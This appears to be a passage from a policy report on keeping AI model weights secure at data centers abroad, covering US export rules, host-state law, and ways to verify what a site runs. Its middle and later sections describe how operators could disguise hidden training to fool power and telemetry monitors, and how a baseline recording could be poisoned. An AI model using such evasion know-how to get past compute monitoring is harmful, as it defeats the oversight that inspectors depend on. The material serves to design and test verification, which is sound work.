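The new rule concerns who uses the computing power. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had held since 2009 that renting out computing power over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that couldn't buy advanced chips could therefore rent them in a third country. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the change as a way to stop companies from getting around the limits on shipping chips. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, which uses "super intelligence" or "SI" where earlier rules used "AI".

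An exporter now needs a license if it knows that its chips will go to a data center that supplies more than 12 million TPP (about 760 H100s) to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another embargoed country. The limit can apply to several linked data centers combined, so spreading the Abu Dhabi campus over several locations would not necessarily raise the allowance. Online shops and social networks can still use the chips to recommend products and posts.

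The control also applies to chips that are already installed. If a data center starts serving Chinese customers above the limit after the original sale, its owner or operator needs a license. Data centers that were already doing so have until mid-February 2027, 90 days from November 19, to get one or "face future export restrictions".

An American developer with a site in the UAE should therefore ask its landlord about the other tenants, because BIS could cut off the chips the developer needs to expand if the landlord breaks the rule. The rule may also give the developer some security, since fewer Chinese tenants means fewer potential thieves in the building. But it still allows up to 12 million TPP of Chinese use without a license, which is more than the single rack a spy would need.

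Otherwise the UAE keeps the advantages it gained in July. The November rule restored license requirements for chips going to groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, but the UAE had left D:4 four months earlier. The UAE is also not among the five countries BIS added because of smuggling risk (Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand). Companies headquartered in the US don't need the new license in those five countries if the exporter reports the shipments.

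BIS can add more countries to the list, and it threatens states that tolerate evasion with import restrictions or a worse export status. The UAE could lose its favored position well within the life of a data center. The rule is also interim and open to comments until January 19, 2027.

No export control specific to model weights remains. General prohibitions still apply, such as those on helping foreign weapons programs or supplying people and companies under sanctions. But since November 2026, an American developer has mostly been able to decide for itself whether to train its next frontier model in Abu Dhabi, keep the checkpoints there or let its researchers use the unreleased model from there.

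### What could still limit a developer

The conditions attached to chip licenses are one possible substitute. For example, a rule on chip sales to China in the Federal Register (2026) requires the buyer to check its customers and prevent unauthorized remote access. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the conditions also cover the chips' physical security and require a laboratory in the United States to test the chips. These conditions protect chips from misuse, but BIS could also use license conditions to protect weights, for instance by copying the output limits from paragraph 15 into a license.

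But BIS can attach conditions to a license only where someone needs one. The July change removed the license requirement for approved companies in the UAE, so BIS lost its most convenient way to impose conditions on them. It could still make a company's approved status depend on its security. A local cloud company in Malaysia or Brazil needs a license, so the US government may now find it easier to demand protection for weights there than in the UAE, which has the biggest campus.

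Agreements between governments can go further, because they can bind the host country. The UAE has already promised to cut its AI ties with China in exchange for chips. In a similar agreement, it could promise not to seek access to an American developer's weights and to allow American inspectors to visit after any suspicious incident. Under the 2025 rule, a country that gave the United States suitable assurances of this general kind could have received up to twice its normal allocation of chips. Approved companies in the UAE can already import chips without a license, so Washington has less to offer in return.

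That leaves company policy, which can be more precise than any of these rules because a developer knows which of its models are unreleased and which share a base with an older one. But a developer can change its policy overnight. It would find the policy harder to abandon in a shortage if it wrote the policy into contracts with investors or large customers, who could then object before exceptions became routine.

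### Host-state law and data embassies

The host state's law still applies to whatever the developer sends, even in a friendly country. The United Kingdom was on the favored list in 2025, but its Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 lets the authorities order a person to hand over a decryption key, and refusing can mean prison. The act treats people as having a key if they have an immediate right to have it sent to them. Keeping the key in another country may therefore not be enough if a local engineer can request it and get it automatically, so the developer needs someone outside the host state who can refuse the request.

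A developer can learn less from the written law in a country where the courts rarely challenge the security services. The UAE's national security adviser controls the company leading the Abu Dhabi project, so a request might reach local staff without a formal order.

A "data embassy" would reduce the legal part of this risk by applying another country's law to a site. In the best-known working example, Estonia keeps copies of important state databases in a Luxembourg data center under a 2017 agreement, and Luxembourg's authorities can't enter without Estonia's permission. But that agreement protects a government's records, and a private developer would need its home government to negotiate something similar.

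Gulf states have offered companies similar arrangements. Under a 2018 Bahraini law, data that foreign customers store in Bahrain's data centers is subject to the law of the customer's home country. In April 2025, Saudi Arabia published for comment a draft Global AI Hub Law that would let designated data centers operate under foreign law. Before relying on the draft, a developer would have to check whether it has taken effect and what exceptions it makes for national security.

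Legal immunity would help most against an ordinary court order, because local staff could lawfully refuse it. It would help much less in a crisis, because the host country can repeal its own statute. A treaty is harder to abandon, but the developer may not learn that the host has broken it until after someone has copied the weights. A site with such immunity should therefore keep its medium or high rating for compelled disclosure unless the developer has made sure that local staff can't export the weights.

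## Checking that a site does only what it was approved for

No export control on weights remains, so company policy and contracts set most of the limits on a foreign site. Those limits have little effect unless someone can check what the site runs, which requires knowing what the parties agreed it would run. The companies behind the largest Gulf projects have published little about what they agreed.

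### What the companies have disclosed

The Emirati company G42 leads the consortium building Stargate UAE, the first gigawatt of the Abu Dhabi campus, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). The operators are two American companies, OpenAI and Oracle, according to mohamedbinzayed.ae's *Global tech alliance launches Stargate UAE* (2025). The first 200 megawatts may not be running yet. In late October, EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) still described them as expected in 2026, and three weeks later IT Business Net's *Abu Dhabi’s 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power* (2026) described them as "supposed to be live this year".

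The announcements mostly suggest that the campus will serve models. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* promises ChatGPT across the country and computing for users up to 2,000 miles away, and G42 (2025) describes the campus as a source of computing and fast inference for the region. Neither company rules out training. The table fills in as much of the exposure profile as possible, and "undisclosed" means neither announcement gives the answer.

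| Entry | Stargate UAE |
|---|---|
| Most complete artifact on site | Undisclosed; at least one finished model if the site serves ChatGPT |
| Form, and who holds the keys | Undisclosed |
| Time on site | Undisclosed |
| Number of copies | Undisclosed; 200 megawatts could power roughly 1,000 racks |
| People and software with access | OpenAI and Oracle as operators; the access of G42's staff is undisclosed |
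| Normal outbound traffic | Undisclosed; text to the region if the site serves customers |
| How long it stays valuable | Depends on which models OpenAI sends |
| **Theft** | Medium at best for any frontier model |
| **Compelled disclosure** | High if anyone in the UAE can export the weights; otherwise medium |
| **Sabotage** | High for training; low or medium for serving |
| **Loss of service** | High unless other sites have spare capacity |

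G42 builds its Emirati data centers entirely from Western hardware and keeps the computers physically separate from the cameras and cooling systems, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks*. These precautions should help against Chinese spies but do less to protect against the host country. CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions* recounts a Wired investigation of DarkMatter, a state-controlled Emirati firm that hacked journalists and activists. DarkMatter dissolved after a scandal in 2019, and G42 reportedly absorbed much of it. The rater should therefore assume that the host country has capable hackers close to G42.

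G42 also intends to show regulators continuously where its American chips are, who controls them and whether their use is authorized. That would help catch smuggling, but the system couldn't distinguish a chip serving an old model from one serving an unreleased model unless it also recorded which model each chip was running. G42's description also doesn't separate training from serving.

A data center operated by an American company can still have a local owner. CSIS, a Washington think tank, reports that the US government approved licenses in late 2024 for advanced chips at a UAE facility that Microsoft operates. Khazna is the main developer of Microsoft's AI data centers in the country. In 2021, G42 owned 60% of Khazna and the state telecommunications company e& owned the rest. e& also works with Huawei, including on reducing its data centers' energy use. Ownership may have changed since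 then, so an AI developer renting from Microsoft there should ask who owns the building now and whose contractors enter it.

The CSIS researchers toured a data center that Microsoft and G42 share. Company representatives told them that its security matched that of typical American commercial sites. The researchers saw nothing to contradict this, but they doubted that commercial security would be enough as state attackers improve. A frontier model there would get a medium rating for theft at best, and only if local staff couldn't reach the plaintext.

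Saudi Arabia's state-backed company Humain plans more than 6 gigawatts of computing and says it is on schedule despite the war, according to الاقتصادية's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026). No single rating can cover all of that capacity, so a developer considering Humain would need a separate profile for each campus, starting with the models it wants to run there.

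### How a site changes category without new construction

A serving site can switch to generating rollouts for reinforcement learning in an afternoon, using the same chips and serving program. It receives updated weights from the trainer in the home country and sends the model's output back there instead of to customers. The site then holds the newest version of an unreleased model, but someone walking through it would see no change.

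Sending a new release to a site approved for older models is even quicker, since the file can arrive in minutes. The temptation is greatest during launch week, when customers overload the home sites. The site's theft-risk rating would rise from low to at least medium, perhaps before the security team heard about it.

An encrypted backup moves into a different exposure category when someone releases the key. This will probably happen during an emergency at home, when few people will want to discuss how the release changes the risk of theft.

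Fine-tuning models for the host country is a less obvious way for a serving site to take on training. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's Jason Kwon spoke in May 2025 of localizing models for partner countries. OpenAI could do that work at home and send only the resulting model abroad. If it did the work in Abu Dhabi, a serving site there would also become a small training site.

All of these changes can have a legitimate reason, which is partly why they are hard to prevent. The original approval should name the permitted activities and model versions and say who may grant an exception. That person should have to produce the new rating before the weights arrive.

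### What each check can show

A contract can give the developer or an auditor the right to check what a site runs, though the contract alone is not proof. It should cover logs, unannounced visits and the landlord's electricity records, and state what happens if someone refuses. License terms can do the same where a license still applies.

The best evidence of whether a site abroad has changed models is the log of the key service at home. If every model has its own decryption key, nobody can open a new release or a backup abroad without leaving an entry in that log. The entry has to identify the exact weights by their fingerprint, because a key for "the current model" would also cover next month's model. The log is reliable only while the weights stay inside protected hardware. Once a plaintext copy exists on an ordinary server, people can move it around the site without requesting another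 key.

A training run that starts from random weights needs no key, so it would not appear in the log. Restricting the machines to signed serving software would prevent such a run, but it would not prevent rollouts, which use the same software.

Limiting the bandwidth between groups of chips inside the building can also make large training runs impractical. Sharing the 2 TB of gradients from a one-trillion-parameter model once would take almost four and a half hours over a 1 gigabit per second link. Serving is less affected when each group runs a whole model, because the groups then need to send little more than text. The limit would be less effective against training methods such as Decoupled DiLoCo, which exchange far less data. It would also interfere with serving systems that process prompts on one group of chips and generate answers on another.

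Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a stricter design that lets data pass only from the chips holding a model's early layers to those holding its later ones. Serving mostly sends data in that direction, whereas training also sends corrections backward. The design would probably need custom network equipment, and they don't know how easily an operator could cheat it. They find counting the chips in each job less promising, because an operator can split a large run into pieces that look harmless.

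Traffic records can show where the output goes. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes a device that records a fingerprint of everything entering and leaving a data center. An auditor could later pick fingerprints at random and demand the matching data, which a separate secure facility would check by rerunning the work. If an operator had misreported one record in 1,000, a sample of 3,200 would have a 96% chance of including at least one false record. The device is still a design, though Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration in a few months. It also depends on someone guarding the building against hidden cables and radios.

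A resident inspector is well suited to checking that a site does only what it was approved for, because they can compare the racks and cables with the plans, follow failed drives to the shredder and talk to technicians. But they can't tell which model a chip holds by looking at it.

| Check | Large training run | Rollouts | Newer model | Opened backup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key log at home | Misses a run from random weights | Shows it | Shows it | Shows it |
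| Signed software only | Prevents it | Misses it | Misses it unless the approval names the model | Prevents it if no approved program can open the file |
| Limits on links between racks | Slow or prevent it | Miss it | Miss it | Miss it |
| Electricity use | Probably shows it | Probably misses it | Probably misses it | Shows a rise |
| Traffic records | May show little | Show regular updates and a single destination | Show one large delivery | May show little |
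| Resident inspector | May notice new cabling | Probably misses it | Probably misses it | May notice racks starting up |

If someone used a storage site to run a model from its backup, the rise in electricity use would be easy to notice, because a single rack of AI chips draws more power than a large archive of checkpoints.

### Telling training from serving by electricity use

A chip's electricity use depends on the work it is doing, and in 2026 several research groups tested whether this could reveal hidden training. They mostly had treaties between rival states in mind, so they assumed the operator would try to cheat.

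In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current sensor around the power cables of one NVIDIA H200. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 open models and 25 kinds of non-AI activity. Their program told training, inference and non-AI work apart with 97% accuracy on models that were new to it. The clearest sign of training was a brief drop in power when the chip updated the weights, because memory speed limits that step.

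The researchers then tried to disguise training as inference in four ways. They tested their detection program on each disguise after fitting it to examples of the other three. It caught at least 99% of the training in three cases. The hardest disguise to detect was training a small LoRA add-on in short bursts between ordinary requests. The program caught this 48% to 88% of the time, and adding a rule that flags the dip in power raised that to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%, which would matter to a developer short of chips.

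A cheaper method uses readings that chips already report, such as temperature, memory use and power. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, collected these once a second from nine types of GPU and identified training with 98.2% accuracy. Accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest disguised cases. The method assumes that nobody can forge the readings, which is easier to accept when a developer is checking machines it controls than when a government is checking the developer.

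Even a program that scores 98% can raise many false alarms across a whole site. Rahman and Tajdari's program wrongly flagged about 3% of the work that wasn't training. If 10,000 chips were all serving customers, one check would flag around 300 of them. An auditor would have to look for alarms that persist or appear on many connected chips at once.

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested a method in which an inspector records a chip's current while the chip does its declared work, then flags any later current that looks different. In 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200, the method flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained hidden training. It also caught all 188 episodes in which training alternated with serving, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

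The weak point is the original recording. Kimpson found that adding 18 windows of training to the 340 used to set the alarm threshold could make the monitor miss the training that looked most like serving. The monitor also raised no alarms on honest work, so an inspector would have seen no sign of a problem. If the recording left out a declared activity altogether, the monitor usually raised constant alarms, which an inspector would notice. Inspectors therefore need to watch the recording being made, repeat it on several days and occasionally test the monitor with training they have hidden themselves. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests recording on the inspector's own chips instead. That prevents tampering, but the patterns then have to carry over to the operator's chips.

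Metering the power supply of a 200-megawatt site would be much simpler than putting a sensor on every chip. About once a second during a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results, so the site's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports simulations in which at least 96% of undisguised runs were detected from five minutes of data, with a 1% false alarm rate. The meter had to take at least two readings a second.

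The most effective disguise tested varied the amount of work in each training step. It hid training in up to 73% of the five-minute periods, but the test still caught 87% of the disguised runs within a day. In a small experiment, the disguise also increased the computation needed for training by 93%. The main limitation given in the paper is that none of the data came from a real data center. Batteries, which an operator may install to smooth the site's demand on the grid, could hide the rhythm of training, and large batches of ordinary inference could imitate it. If the site has permission to fine-tune, it is hard to distinguish a small permitted run from a large forbidden one using meter readings.

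Total electricity use is a poor guide to how much work a site did, because the energy per calculation depends on the number format and the data. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured this on NVIDIA A100 chips. In the worst case, an inspector couldn't use the power record to rule out hidden work equal to 116% of what the machine could do in its declared format. The figure fell to 5.9% when the inspector could rerun the declared work and impose several restrictions.

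The larger gap for deciding where weights may go is that all of this research is on detecting training. Generating rollouts is inference, so a detector built to distinguish training from inference should classify it as permitted. A newer model may also look much like the older one it replaces. Kimpson's method might detect the difference, since it flags anything unfamiliar, but the test used only one small model. A power meter is therefore worth having at a serving site, but it can't replace the key log.

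### A worked audit

Suppose a developer has a 100-rack site abroad with approval to serve one older model, Model A, which passed all four checks for a non-frontier model. The developer claims that in October the site served Model A to customers and held no other weights.

The auditor asks for six things:

- the key service's log, with the fingerprint of every model it released a key for
- the list of programs allowed to run
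- incoming and outgoing traffic for each rack, with its source or destination
- electricity use for each rack
- records of drives that entered or left the building
- a random sample of outputs, with the requests that produced them

Every entry in the key log includes the name "Model A", but 30 entries, starting on October 9, carry a different fingerprint and the label "Model A, test build". The traffic records show that the 30 racks in those entries received about 4 gigabytes from the developer's home network every ten minutes, day and night, and sent almost all their output to one address there. Their electricity use also stayed level at night, when the other racks had fewer customers. The program that looks for training raised no alarm.

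This suggests reinforcement learning, with the site generating rollouts, but doesn't prove it. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in a nuclear inspection, which starts an inquiry but may have an innocent cause. The auditor has the key service stop issuing new keys for the test build, preserves the logs and asks for an explanation within a day. The research team replies that it was testing a fine-tuned version of Model A for a customer.

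The auditor can test that explanation by rerunning some of the requests at home on the version the team describes. Nearly a third of the racks are involved, so if they produced a similar share of the outputs, a random sample of ten would have a 97% chance of including at least one of theirs. A larger sample would still help, because chips don't always round numbers in the same order, and even outputs that did come from that version may not match exactly. In this example, the outputs fit Model A badly but the developer's unreleased successor well.

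The claim was therefore false for 23 days. The developer stops the 30 racks, clears their memory and checks every drive and large transfer that left the site since October 9. The site's rating for theft in that period changes from low to medium at best. These checks can't prove that nobody copied the successor, so the developer has to plan as if a rival might have it. It should also require someone outside the research team to approve each new fingerprint, since a misleading label was enough to get past the original rule.

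### Who could inspect a site abroad

The developer's own security team can do most of this audit cheaply, and much of it without traveling. But the team works for managers who may want the extra computing, so an outside auditor should at least see the key log and choose the samples. Investors or large customers could require this in their contracts. American officials could also inspect the site, but would need the host government's consent.

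Because a host state controls its territory, it can refuse inspectors visas or entry to the building, hold their measuring equipment at customs, forbid anyone to take logs or drives out of the country, and tell local employees not to answer questions. It may have a legitimate reason for doing so. The Straits Times reports that Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, expects Stargate UAE to connect every Emirati government agency to advanced AI, and that officials are considering where to put machines with military data. Few governments would let foreign inspectors near such machines. Keeping them in a separate building would give the host less reason to close the rest of the site to inspectors.

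The host or the developer might also object to the sensors. Other researchers have recovered details of a model from the physical signals of the chip running it, so an inspector's sensor could be used for spying. A slower sensor would reveal less, and Gargiulo and Kulp found that their results barely changed when they kept only one reading in 256. A meter on the building's power supply would reveal even less, but the inspector should own it, because a state-owned electricity company could alter its records.

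In return for allowing inspections, the UAE might ask to inspect American sites on the same terms. G42 has computing sites in California, Minnesota, Texas and New York, and its chief executive has promised "symmetry" between what it builds in the two countries. The request would be hard to dismiss as unreasonable, though the US government might not welcome it.

The host can't block evidence that is already in the developer's home country, which includes the key log, the software approvals and the home end of every private link. An audit should rely on this evidence first and use site visits to check what it doesn't cover. The contract can also set an automatic consequence for refusing a visit. For example, the key service could stop releasing keys to the site if inspectors can't enter within 48 hours of a request. Machines already running could continue for a while, but the host would know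 the consequence in advance.
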